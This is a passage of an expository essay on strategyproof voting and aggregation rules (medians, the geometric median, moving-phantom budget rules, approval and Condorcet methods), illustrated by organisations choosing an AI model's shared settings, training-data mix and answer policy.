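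The firm wants a looser threshold and no other change, so its ideal point is (1, 0, 0). The publisher wants only longer answers, (0, 1, 0), and the hospital only more direct ones, (0, 0, 1). On each setting, two of the three organisations want 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0). If each organisation's loss is its straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the result, each loses 1. At (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), each would lose √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.82. All three would prefer this compromise, so the coordinate-wise median isn't Pareto efficient here, although the median is always Pareto efficient when there is only one setting.

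The comparison depends on how an organisation weighs one large deviation against several small ones. If its loss is the sum of the absolute differences, that loss is 1 at the median, (0, 0, 0), and 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 at the compromise, so all three organisations prefer the median. With this loss, the coordinate-wise median is always Pareto efficient, because the median of each setting minimises the total loss on that setting. A designer therefore needs to know whether the organisations' losses grow more than proportionately with the size of a deviation.

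### When honesty is still best

A lie about one setting either leaves that setting's median unchanged or moves it further from the liar's ideal on the same side. The honest result therefore lies between the liar's ideal and the dishonest result on every setting. Honesty is best for any organisation that prefers the nearer of two such results.

Organisations with *separable* preferences meet this condition if they also have a single peak on each setting. Preferences are separable if the ranking of two values of one setting never depends on the values of the others (Border and Jordan, *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, 1981 working paper, published in a journal in 1983). Changing the dishonest result to the honest one, one setting at a time, makes such an organisation better off at every step.

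Separability can easily fail. A hospital might accept a looser threshold as long as the model words its answers more carefully. Suppose its ideal is 0.5 for both threshold and directness, and write a and b for how far the result exceeds 0.5 on each. Its loss is a² + b² + 1.5ab, where the last term makes exceeding 0.5 on both settings worse than the sum of the losses from each excess alone. The other two organisations report (0.7, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4). If the hospital is honest, the result is (0.7, 0.4) and its loss is 0.02. If it reports 0.35 for directness, the result is (0.7, 0.35) and its loss falls to 0.0175.

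Border and Jordan prove that this problem has no general solution. If stakeholders may have any quadratic losses like the hospital's, including those with a small cross term, the only strategyproof and unanimous rules for two or more settings are dictatorships.

A designer can avoid the problem if every organisation makes the same trade-off. The hospital's loss equals 0.875(a + b)² + 0.125(a − b)², which has no cross term between the sum and the difference. If all three organisations had losses of this form, the group could take the median of threshold plus directness and the median of threshold minus directness, then solve for the two settings. The rule would be strategyproof again. For this to work, the organisations must share the same cross term and the designer must know it in advance, which seems realistic only when the trade-off comes from how the model works and not from what each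 organisation values.

### What the rules have in common

Border and Jordan show that when preferences are separable, any strategyproof and unanimous rule uses only the reported ideal points and decides each setting from the reports about that setting alone. Each setting then has its own one-dimensional rule from the family that Moulin described with phantoms. The group can use different phantoms for different settings, for example to make the threshold hard to loosen while taking a plain median for length.

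Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, reach a similar conclusion for a multidimensional version of single-peaked preferences. They assume, as the argument for honesty above did, that a stakeholder prefers policy x to policy y whenever x lies between the stakeholder's ideal point and y on every setting. They prove that every strategyproof rule under which all policies can win is a generalised median scheme, in which stakeholders may have unequal influence.

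*Strategy-proofness on Euclidean spaces* (Storcken, Peters and colleagues, 1997) shows that a strategyproof rule must treat the settings separately if it also satisfies either unanimity or Pareto efficiency. Strategyproofness alone doesn't force this.

Choosing each setting separately can leave every organisation much worse off when they care about different settings. If each organisation in the example with three ideal points cares a hundred times as much about the setting it wants to change as about either of the others, then with squared differences it loses 100 at (0, 0, 0) and only 2 at (1, 1, 1). The coordinate-wise median still selects (0, 0, 0). Border and Jordan's theorem covers these preferences too, so no strategyproof and unanimous rule can respond to the weights. A negotiator would quickly find (1, 1, 1), since each organisation could give way on the two settings it hardly cares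 about.

### Two settings are easier than three

If losses are straight-line distances, the inefficiency in the three-point example can't occur with two settings and an odd number of organisations. With such losses, a result is Pareto efficient exactly when it lies in the smallest convex region that contains all the ideal points, because any point outside that region can be moved closer to every ideal at once.

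To see why the median stays inside, suppose it lay outside. Then some straight line through it would have every ideal point strictly on one side, leaving at least one whole quadrant around the median empty, say the one where both settings are at or below their medians. But a majority of organisations are at or below the median on the first setting, and a majority are at or below it on the second. Two majorities share at least one member, whose ideal lies in that quadrant, so it can't be empty. With three settings the argument fails, because three majorities need not have a member in common. In the example, the publisher and the hospital want the threshold at 0, the firm and the hospital want the length at 0, and the firm and the publisher want directness at 0, but no organisation wants all three at 0.

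According to *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton, 2012), Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved in *Pareto Optimality, Anonymity, and Strategy-Proofness in Location Problems* (1992) that with two settings and an odd number of stakeholders, the anonymous, Pareto efficient and strategyproof rules are exactly the coordinate-wise medians without phantoms. The group may rotate the axes first, because straight-line distance favours no direction. With three or more settings, or with an even number of stakeholders, no rule has all three properties. As an example with an even number, suppose two organisations have ideals (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the median rule takes the lower report on each setting, the result is (0, 0), but both organisations would prefer (0.5, 0.5).

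Even an efficient result can have a higher total distance than necessary. Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020), in *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location*, calculate the worst case for two settings. For an odd number n of stakeholders, the approximation ratio is

√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1),

which is about 1.12 for three stakeholders and 1.20 for five, and approaches 1.41 as the group grows. For an even number it is √2, again about 1.41. They also prove that, for odd n, no other anonymous strategyproof rule that avoids chance has a lower ratio.

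With three organisations, the worst case occurs when the ideals are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.25). The coordinate-wise median is (0.5, 0), and the distances to it add up to 1.25. Choosing the third organisation's ideal would reduce the total to about 1.118. The proof for three organisations shows that any other arrangement can be turned into a triangle like this one without lowering the ratio.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers cite Meir's result that the ratio is at most √m for m settings. For three settings, this bound is about 1.73, while the ratio in the three-point example is 3/2.45, or about 1.22. If the group instead minimises the sum of squared distances, the worst-case bound of 2 for a single setting holds for any number of settings, because squared distance is a sum over the settings.

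### Trading votes

No group of organisations can gain by coordinating its reports on a single setting, but a group can gain when there are two. In the same triangle, the firm is at (0, 0), the publisher at (1, 0) and the hospital at (0.5, 0.25). The honest result is (0.5, 0), so the firm would like a lower first setting and the hospital a higher second one. If they agree that the hospital will report 0.4 on the first setting and the firm will report 0.1 on the second, the result becomes (0.4, 0.1). The firm's distance from the result falls from 0.5 to 0.41 and the hospital's from 0.25 to 0.18, while the publisher's rises from 0.5 to 0.61.

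Each partner would do still better by breaking the agreement. If the hospital keeps its promise and the firm reports honestly, the result is (0.4, 0) and the firm's distance is 0.40. Under a strategyproof rule, honest reporting is each partner's best option even when the others keep to the agreement, so such deals would be hard to enforce if reports were secret.

Bordes and colleagues prove that with two or more settings and straight-line distances, dictatorships are the only rules that allow every policy to win and never let a coalition gain by lying together. For two stakeholders and two settings, they fix the first stakeholder's report and look at the results the second can bring about. Efficiency and honesty together require this set to be a single point, the whole plane or a disc around the first stakeholder's ideal. They show that a disc would make lying worthwhile in other cases. That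 leaves a single point, which makes the first stakeholder a dictator, or the whole plane, which makes the second one a dictator.

### The geometric median

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reported ideals. With a single setting, it is the ordinary median. In the three-point example it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the compromise that everyone prefers to (0, 0, 0). For any number of settings, it lies in the smallest convex region containing the ideals, so it is Pareto efficient for straight-line distances.

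*On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes the geometric median as the outcome of a tug-of-war. Each stakeholder pulls the result towards its report with the same force, however far away the report is, and the result settles where the forces cancel. Even a colluding minority can therefore move the geometric median only a limited distance, whereas a single stakeholder can move the mean anywhere if reports are unbounded.

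A stakeholder can still gain by changing the direction of its pull, although nobody can in the three-point example because of its symmetry. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple case with three stakeholders, in which one stakeholder can gain by lying when one of the other two is extremely far away. If it reports honestly, the result is almost 1.15 times as far from its ideal as the best result it could get by lying.

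A rule is *α-strategyproof* if the honest result is never more than 1 + α times as far from a stakeholder's ideal as the result of its best lie. The geometric median isn't α-strategyproof for any α, however large. The worst cases arise when the other reports fall almost along a line, which could happen if a public argument split a group over the refusal threshold while hardly anyone disagreed about length. One more report can then move the result much further along the line than across it. A stakeholder that disagrees with the group on both settings gains by exaggerating its view of the threshold, where its report has more effect. If everyone does this, the reports fall even closer to a line and the incentive to exaggerate grows, so the vote could end up reflecting only the most divisive setting.

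Large gains need an ideal point in a very particular place, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider them unlikely in practice. They also prove a bound for large groups whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution over at least five settings. The bound depends on the curvature of the average distance at the geometric median, which measures how strongly the average rises as one moves away in each direction. Let Λ be the largest curvature divided by the smallest. With high probability, the gain then stays close to or below

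α = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give this formula as an exact value in two dimensions and a lower bound in more, but it is exact in any number of dimensions by Kantorovich's inequality. If the curvature is the same in every direction, α is 0. If the largest curvature is 4 times the smallest, α is 0.25, and if it is 100 times the smallest, α is 4.05. In a simulation with 500,000 reports from a two-dimensional normal distribution, where 1 per cent of the votes were strategic, the gains were also larger when the distribution was more stretched.

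One remedy is to rescale the settings before calculating the geometric median, so that stakeholders pull less strongly on the divisive ones. With the right rescaling, the most a stakeholder can gain by misreporting approaches zero as the group grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to compute it. It would also have to suit stakeholders who care about different settings.

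One application is moderating or recommending online content, where activists, companies and politicians all want to influence what the system removes, labels or promotes. In a collaborative scoring system, each person might score thousands of posts or videos, and each item is then one setting. The coordinate-wise median would give each person a full vote on every item. The geometric median gives each person one unit of pull to spread over all the items, so pulling harder on one means pulling less on the rest. That may be a reason to prefer the geometric median when participants score many items and the designer can tolerate some strategic reporting. A group with an odd number of members choosing two settings has less reason to risk strategic reporting, since the coordinate-wise median is then both efficient and strategyproof.

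### Shares that must add up to one

Some settings constrain each other. Suppose the three organisations are choosing what shares of their model's training data will be code, books and medical text. The shares must add up to 1. If the firm wants only code, the publisher only books and the hospital only medical text, their ideal points are again (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is still (0, 0, 0), which is not feasible because its shares add up to 0. Sui and Boutilier note that guarantees of strategyproofness and efficiency often fail when only some points are feasible.

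The geometric median gives each kind of data a third, but stakeholders can manipulate it. For straight-line distances, a group can instead rotate the axes. The possible combinations of three shares that add up to 1 form a triangle, so an odd group can take medians along two perpendicular axes within it. By the argument about majorities, the result is always feasible. If one axis measures code minus books and the other measures medical text against the rest, the result in the example is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The hospital gets nothing, and with different axes another stakeholder would have got nothing instead. A group would probably want a *neutral* rule, one that treats the kinds of data alike.

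*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, by Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan, presents a family of neutral rules for any number of shares. They assume that a stakeholder's loss is the *total absolute deviation*, the sum of the absolute differences between its ideal shares and the chosen ones. A hospital whose ideal is (0, 0.5, 0.5) would lose 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8 from the mixture (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Every misplaced percentage point counts the same. This is doubtful for a training mixture, since the first few per cent of medical text may improve the model's medical answers much more than later ones do. Still, the assumption allows far more strategyproof rules than utility that is linear in the shares would.

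### Moving phantoms

Freeman and his co-authors start with n + 1 phantoms for n stakeholders, all at 0. The phantoms rise to 1 along paths that the designer fixed in advance, and their positions are the same for every share. At each moment, every share has a median, taken over the n reports for that share and the n + 1 phantoms. These medians all start at 0 and end at 1, so their sum goes from 0 to the number of shares. The medians never fall or jump, so at some moment they add up to exactly 1. The rule stops there and adopts them.

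In the version called *independent markets*, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise, apart from any that have reached 1. With three stakeholders, the phantoms are at 0, t, 2t and 3t. In the three-point example, the reports for each share are 1, 0 and 0, so the median of the seven numbers is t. The three medians add up to 1 when t = 1/3, so each kind of data gets a third.

Their numerical example shows how the phantoms work when reports are less extreme. Suppose the hospital proposes (0, 0.5, 0.5) for code, books and medical text, the publisher (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the firm (0.9, 0, 0.1).

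| Phantoms | Code | Books | Medical text | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The rule stops at the third row and selects (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

A median's phantoms normally have to stay fixed while reports come in, but here a stakeholder's report affects where they stop. The proof of strategyproofness therefore splits the effect of a lie into two stages. In the first stage, the phantoms stay in place, and a lie can only move each median away from the liar's ideal. Suppose the hospital wants more medical text and reports (0, 0, 1). The median for books falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which is 0.2 further from the hospital's ideal, and the other two medians don't change. The shares now add up to 0.8, so in the second stage the phantoms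 rise until the shares add up to 1 again. This can reduce the hospital's loss by at most the amount it adds to the shares, which is never more than the loss added in the first stage. The final result is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the hospital's loss increases from 0.8 to 1.

Independent markets also gives the equilibrium result of a simpler voting game. In that game, each organisation gets one credit for every kind of data and spends as much of each credit as it likes, and the shares are proportional to the credits spent. Organisations would spend strategically, and Freeman and his co-authors prove that the game's only equilibrium result is the mixture that independent markets selects from honest reports. For a single setting, evenly spaced phantoms match the stable outcome of the mean rule, and this result extends that match to several shares.

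### Proportional or efficient

The independent markets rule is proportional, as evenly spaced phantoms are for a single setting. If each stakeholder wants only one kind of data, each kind's share equals the fraction of stakeholders who want it. But with more than two kinds, no proportional rule in the moving-phantom family is Pareto efficient.

The loss can be substantial. Suppose there are four kinds of data, and all three organisations want 80 per cent general web text. For the remaining 20 per cent, the firm wants code, the publisher wants books and the hospital wants medical text. With phantoms at 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the median for web text is 0.5 and the median for each of the others is 1/6. These medians add up to 1, so the independent markets rule selects them, and each organisation loses about 0.67. If the group instead used 80 per cent web text and divided the rest equally among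 the other three kinds, each would lose about 0.27.

*Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* shows that exactly one moving-phantom rule is Pareto efficient. Its phantoms move one at a time from 0 to 1. The rule minimises the stakeholders' total loss and, if several mixtures tie, selects the most even one. It chooses the better mixture in the web-text example. On the reports in the table, it selects (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), with a total loss of 2.0, compared with 2.2 for independent markets.

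But the efficient rule can leave a large minority with nothing. If a hundred stakeholders want only code and ninety-nine want only books, it selects only code. It seems better for organisations whose members agree on most of the mixture, while the independent markets rule protects minorities in groups with sharply opposed aims.

### Distance from the mean

The mean of the proposals is a natural standard of fairness for shares because it is proportional and gives every proposal the same weight. A strategyproof rule can't always match the mean, so researchers measure how far from it a rule's outcome can be. With two shares, the rule with evenly spaced phantoms has the smallest worst-case distance of any phantom rule. Freeman and his co-authors credit this result to Caragiannis and colleagues.

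The phantoms limit that distance. If the rule gives code a share y, at least a fraction y of the stakeholders must have proposed y or more. The mean proposed share of code is therefore at least y², so it falls short of y by at most y − y², which never exceeds 1/4. The same reasoning about the other share shows that the mean exceeds y by at most 1/4. Because the two shares sum to 1, both deviate from their means by the same amount, so the total absolute deviation is at most 1/2. Four stakeholders reach this limit if two propose 50 per cent code and two propose none, because the rule then selects 50 per cent while the mean is 25 per cent. Under the plain median the deviation can come close to 1, as in the vote of a hundred against ninety-nine.

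With more shares, either rule can be closer to the mean. For the reports in the table, independent markets is 0.13 from the mean and the efficient rule is about 0.23 from it. In the web-text example, independent markets is 0.6 from the mean, while the efficient rule selects the mean exactly.

Freeman and his co-authors couldn't find a strategyproof rule for three or more shares that was anonymous, neutral and continuous but outside the moving-phantom family. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) still listed the existence of such a rule as an open question. Such a rule might have come closer to a fair division than any moving-phantom rule can. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024), de Berg, Freeman and colleagues constructed a class of these rules, but they also proved that the known lower bounds on the worst-case distance from a fair division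 apply to every strategyproof, anonymous, neutral and continuous rule. To get below those bounds, a designer would have to give up one of these properties, for example by treating some kinds of data differently from others.

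## Other restrictions on preferences that permit honest rules

Median rules need policies that lie along a line, or that combine several settings that each lie along one. The options in many decisions have no natural order. Suppose a hospital, a university and a software firm share a model and must decide how it handles questions about medicines. The model could refer the user to a pharmacist (*referral*), quote official guidance (*guidance*), ask about the user's circumstances first (*interview*) or answer directly (*answer*). The organisations might not agree whether guidance is more cautious than an interview. A strategyproof rule can still exist if their preferences are restricted in some other way.

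### Acceptable or unacceptable

A stakeholder has *dichotomous* preferences if it finds every policy either acceptable or unacceptable and doesn't care which policy it gets within either group. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about strict rankings, so it doesn't apply to dichotomous preferences over three or more policies, which always contain a tie.

Under *approval voting*, each stakeholder reports every policy it accepts, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Ties go to the policy that comes first in a fixed order, which in this example runs from left to right.

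| | Referral | Guidance | Interview | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | accepts | accepts | | |
| University | | accepts | accepts | |
| Firm | | | accepts | accepts |
| Approvals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Guidance wins on the tie-break. The firm finds guidance unacceptable but can't get a better result. It already approves the interview, so it can't raise the interview's score, and it doesn't approve guidance, so it has no approval to withdraw. If it also approved referral, referral would win, which it finds just as unacceptable.

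The same reasoning proves that approval voting is strategyproof for any number of stakeholders and policies. Let w be the winner when a stakeholder reports honestly. If the stakeholder accepts w, it can't do better. If it doesn't, its honest report already approves every policy it accepts and no others, so a lie can only lower the scores of acceptable policies or raise the scores of unacceptable ones. After the lie, w still beats every acceptable policy, on approvals or on the tie-break, so any policy that overtakes w is also unacceptable to the stakeholder.

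A group whose members all reject w can't gain by lying together either, for the same reason. But a satisfied stakeholder can lie to help someone else without becoming worse off. If the university withdraws its approval of guidance, the interview wins. The firm is then satisfied, the university is as satisfied as before, and the hospital is worse off.

Requiring strategyproofness does not reduce welfare under these preferences. The approval winner satisfies as many stakeholders as any policy can, so it is Pareto efficient, and it maximises social welfare if every stakeholder's satisfaction counts equally.

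### When acceptability comes in degrees

The proof fails if the university accepts both guidance and an interview but prefers the interview. Suppose it values the interview at 1, guidance at 0.8, a referral at 0.1 and an answer at 0. If it approves only the interview, the interview wins and the university's utility rises from 0.8 to 1. That ballot isn't an outright lie, because the university prefers the interview to everything it left out. Its ranking therefore no longer determines a single honest ballot.

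The university now has to guess what the others will do. If the firm had approved only answer, leaving out guidance would have produced a four-way tie, which referral would have won, giving the university a utility of 0.1.

The result can also be inefficient. If all three organisations accept both guidance and the interview but prefer the interview, guidance still wins on the tie-break.

The possible gain from misreporting is small if preferences are nearly dichotomous. Suppose a stakeholder approves every policy above some utility level, and within both the acceptable and unacceptable groups, the best policy is worth at most ε more than the worst. If the winner is acceptable, no other policy is worth more than ε above it. If the winner is unacceptable, the proof above shows that a different report can only lead to another unacceptable policy, which is worth at most ε more. For the university,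 ε is 0.2.

### Giving minorities a share

The approval winner can leave a large minority with nothing it accepts. A group could avoid this by mixing policies, for example by randomly assigning each conversation a policy with fixed probabilities. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong studied such mixtures in *Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (2005), measuring a stakeholder's utility as the total share of the mixture that goes to policies the stakeholder accepts.

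Suppose five stakeholders choose a mixture of policies A, B, C and D. The first accepts only A, the second A and C, the third A and D, the fourth B and C, and the fifth B and D. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules, each of which lacks one desirable property.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
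| Utilitarian | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | a positive share for everyone |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Pareto efficiency |
| Nash | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | strategyproofness |

The *utilitarian* rule divides everything among the policies with the most approvals. Here only A has the most approvals, so the fourth and fifth stakeholders get nothing. The *conditional utilitarian* rule gives each stakeholder an equal share, here 20 per cent, and assigns it to whichever of that stakeholder's acceptable policies have the most approvals. The *Nash* rule maximises the product of the stakeholders' utilities, which prevents anyone's utility from falling to zero.

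The conditional utilitarian result is inefficient because moving C's 10 per cent to A and D's 10 per cent to B would raise the first stakeholder's utility from 60 to 70 per cent without changing anyone else's. Yet each of the four policies is Pareto efficient on its own. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) credits Duddy with the result that, with dichotomous preferences, a mixture of efficient policies can be inefficient only if there are at least five stakeholders.

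Bogomolnaia and her co-authors proved that no rule that guarantees each of n stakeholders a utility of at least 1/n can be efficient, strategyproof and even-handed between stakeholders and between policies. They conjectured that no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee even that everyone gets a utility above zero. Brandl and his co-authors confirmed this in 2021 for six or more stakeholders and four or more policies. Their computer-aided proof uses 386 combinations of reports.

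A shorter argument, with only five stakeholders, is enough if the rule must also treat all stakeholders alike and all policies alike. If such a rule is efficient and gives everyone a positive utility, it must give C and D equal shares in the example, because their support is symmetric. Those shares must be zero, since moving C's share to A and D's to B would otherwise be an improvement, so the rule divides everything between A and B.

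Now suppose the fifth stakeholder really accepts A and B, while the others are as before. B and C then have symmetric support and receive equal shares. These shares must be positive, because the fourth stakeholder accepts nothing else. The fifth stakeholder doesn't accept C, so its utility is below 100 per cent. If it falsely reports that it accepts B and D, it recreates the original example, in which A and B share everything. Its utility then rises to 100 per cent, so the rule isn't strategyproof.

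Under the Nash rule, this lie raises the fifth stakeholder's utility from about 87 to 100 per cent. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, prove that no lie can more than double a stakeholder's utility under this rule. The bound also holds when stakeholders can report any concave utility over mixtures, so it doesn't depend on dichotomous preferences. Under three other well-known rules, the worst-case factor grows in proportion to the number of stakeholders or policies.

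The bound of 2 is also the best possible for any rule with one of the Nash rule's fairness guarantees. Under that guarantee, if all members of a group accept some common policy, their average utility must be at least the group's share of all stakeholders. In simulations by Aziz and his co-authors, somebody could gain by lying under the Nash rule in almost every case, but never by much. Stakeholders who want to protect minorities could reasonably accept that, particularly if they know little about one another's preferences. If they need exact strategyproofness, they can use the conditional utilitarian rule and accept some waste.

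### A policy that beats every other by majority

Suppose official guidance turns out to be too patchy to quote, which leaves three policies. The organisations now rank them strictly.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | referral | interview | answer |
| University | interview | referral | answer |
| Firm | answer | interview | referral |

The university and the firm prefer the interview to the referral, and the university and the hospital prefer it to the answer. The interview is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, the policy that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The *Condorcet domain* consists of all combinations of rankings that have such a winner. With an odd number of stakeholders, it includes every combination of single-peaked preferences.

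Within this domain, choosing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof. Suppose a lie changes the winner from x to y. Then a majority ranked x above y before the lie, and a majority ranks y above x after it. The liar must therefore have moved y above x in its report, so it actually prefers x and has made itself worse off. If a group lies together, at least one member must have made the same switch, and that member ends up worse off.

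Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, describe all the strategyproof and *non-imposing* rules on this domain, including lotteries. A rule is non-imposing if every policy wins with certainty for at least one combination of rankings. They call a lottery rule strategyproof if lying never raises a stakeholder's expected utility, for any utilities consistent with its true ranking.

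With an odd number of stakeholders, a rule has both properties if and only if it is a mixture of dictatorships and the majority rule. For example, a group could adopt the Condorcet winner with probability 0.7 and otherwise adopt the favourite of a randomly drawn stakeholder. Only the majority rule has no dictatorial part. With an even number of stakeholders, no single stakeholder can change the strict Condorcet winner from one policy to another. The result for odd numbers also holds for even numbers if the group breaks majority ties by a fixed ranking and expands the domain accordingly.

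The strategyproofness proof assumes that the reports still have a Condorcet winner after the lie, but they might not. If the hospital falsely reports the ranking referral, answer, interview, then answer beats interview, interview beats referral, and referral beats answer, so the group needs a fallback rule. If that rule picks one of the three at random, and the hospital values referral at 1, interview at 0.3 and answer at 0, the lie raises the hospital's expected utility from 0.3 to about 0.43.

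No fallback can solve this problem in general. Suppose the domain also contains even one combination of rankings without a Condorcet winner, and suitable chains of small changes to the rankings connect it to the rest. Brandt and his co-authors prove that the only strategyproof and non-imposing rules are then random dictatorships, which draw one stakeholder with fixed probabilities and adopt its favourite policy.

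To see why, take any policy x in such a combination. Some majority prefers another policy y to x. If everyone in that majority moves y to the top, y becomes the Condorcet winner, but nobody moves any policy from one side of x to the other. Strategyproofness then requires the probability of x to stay the same. Since x isn't the Condorcet winner, all of that probability comes from the dictatorial part of the rule. This is true of every policy, so the dictatorial part accounts for all the probability, leaving none for the majority rule.

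### Knowing how strongly stakeholders prefer their favourite

Even if stakeholders can rank policies in any order, a designer may know something about how strong their preferences are. In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) asks which rules are possible if strategyproofness is required only for stakeholders whose utilities lie in a given set. If the set contains all utilities, Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that the only anonymous and unanimous strategyproof rule is a random dictatorship with equal probabilities. Under this rule, even if 999 of 1,000 stakeholders agree, the remaining one has a 1/1,000 chance of getting its way.

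Lederer's first alternative adopts a policy outright if all but k of the n stakeholders rank it first, and otherwise draws a stakeholder at random. Write u₁ for a stakeholder's utility from its best policy, u₂ for its second-best and uₘ for its worst. The rule is strategyproof for exactly those stakeholders with

u₁ − u₂ ≥ k(u₂ − uₘ).

Suppose k is 1 and there are five stakeholders. Three rank the interview first, one ranks answer first, and the hospital ranks referral first, then the interview, then answer. If the hospital is honest, the interview is chosen with a probability of 60 per cent and the other two with 20 per cent each. If it ranks the interview first, the interview wins for certain. Suppose the hospital's utility is 1 for referral, x for the interview and 0 for answer. Its expected utility is 0.2 + 0.6x if it is honest and x if it lies, so it gains by lying if x is above 0.5.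 With a larger k, the rule settles more cases without a lottery, but each stakeholder must care even more about getting its favourite for honesty to be its best choice.

Another rule adopts any policy that more than half of the stakeholders rank first, and otherwise draws with equal probability from all policies that somebody ranks first. It is strategyproof for stakeholders whose second-best policy is worth no more to them than the average of all the policies. A stakeholder with utilities of 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0 meets this condition, because 0.3 is below the average of 0.375. The condition doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders, but it becomes demanding when there are many policies. If most of them are nearly worthless to a stakeholder, the stakeholder's second choice must be too. Lederer shows that, among rules that depend only on how often each policy appears in each place, no rule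 can do much better than these two.

Lederer proves that with four or more policies, no strategyproof rule always adopts a Condorcet winner when there is one, even if every ranking comes with a single known set of utilities. The proof covers five stakeholders, seven stakeholders and all numbers from nine upwards. With three policies, such a rule exists if everyone's middle policy lies exactly halfway in utility between their best and worst. It adopts the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws from all three policies with equal probability. In the earlier example, the hospital would then value the interview at 0.5 and gain nothing by lying, because its lie would replace a certain 0.5 with an expected 0.5.

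Lederer finds that the main obstacle is stakeholders who are almost indifferent between their two favourite policies. Suppose the utility gap between their best and second-best policies is at most ε/2 times the gap between their second- and third-best. Then no strategyproof rule that avoids Pareto-inefficient policies can guarantee a probability of ℓ/n + ε to every policy that ℓ of the n stakeholders rank first. If nine out of ten stakeholders share a favourite and ε is 0.05, such a rule can't guarantee that policy a probability of 95 per cent.

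Such a stakeholder often has little at stake when it lies to get its second choice instead of its first. Under the impossibility result, even the smallest gain from lying counts. A designer who can tolerate small gains may therefore do better with approval voting, where near-indifference limits how much a stakeholder can gain by lying.

### How a designer could check

A designer can't tell from the reports alone whether a restriction holds. A stakeholder with finely graded preferences still submits an ordinary approval ballot, and a false ranking can create a Condorcet winner where the honest rankings had none. As with thresholds, the designer needs separate evidence, preferably from private ratings.

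Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *Dichotomous Preferences*, used such ratings to test how common dichotomous preferences are among voters. Their data came from surveys around two French presidential elections and an Austrian regional election, and from an international dataset with more than 200,000 respondents in 172 elections. They thought voters were unlikely to be strictly indifferent within each group, so they tested two weaker conditions.

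One condition holds if a voter's ratings differ less within the groups of candidates they approved and disapproved than between those groups. About 50 to 70 per cent of respondents met it. The other uses only the ratings and holds if two clusters describe them better than three or more. About 50 to 65 per cent met it. Barbaro and Kurella call dichotomous preferences a generally good approximation, but accept that they don't adequately describe roughly 30 to 40 per cent of respondents.

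Even respondents who pass these tests may have a reason to misreport, because two clearly separate groups can still contain a favourite and a second choice, as the university's do. For approval voting, a designer should look at the spread of utility within each group, which limits how much a respondent can gain by misreporting. Between 10 and 30 per cent of respondents, depending on the dataset, also rated some disapproved candidate at least as highly as one they approved, though many of these cases were ties.

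Brandt and his co-authors cite strong evidence that real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. Discussion may make such winners more common. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after reading balanced material and discussing it. After deliberation, the participants' rankings came closer to fitting a single line. The change was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement on what to do did not fully explain it.

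These findings concern citizens and public issues, and organisations that have built products on a shared model may have different preferences. Organisations would also learn more about what the others want through discussion, which would make it easier for them to find a lie that benefits them if the restriction does not hold. A designer could collect the private ratings after the discussion but before choosing the rule.

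### When a few stakeholders don't fit

Under approval voting and Lederer's rules, as under the median, stakeholders that fit the restriction have no reason to lie even if others don't fit it. But a few stakeholders that don't fit it can still change the result for everyone. When the university leaves guidance off its ballot, the hospital loses a policy it accepts, and it couldn't have done better by changing its own report.

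The guarantee for Condorcet winners is more fragile, because the restriction applies to all the stakeholders' rankings taken together. A single unusual ranking can mean that there is no Condorcet winner. Even stakeholders with ordinary preferences may then gain by lying, depending on how the rule chooses a policy in that case.

Large majorities provide some protection. One stakeholder can change the margin between two policies by at most two votes, by switching its support from one to the other. If one policy beats every other by more than 2k votes in the reports, no group of k or fewer stakeholders could have changed the result by reporting differently. In a group of a thousand, for example, a winner with a margin of at least 101 votes over every rival is safe against any 50 stakeholders. A one-vote margin among three organisations gives no such protection.

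## Whole policies as points in a polytope

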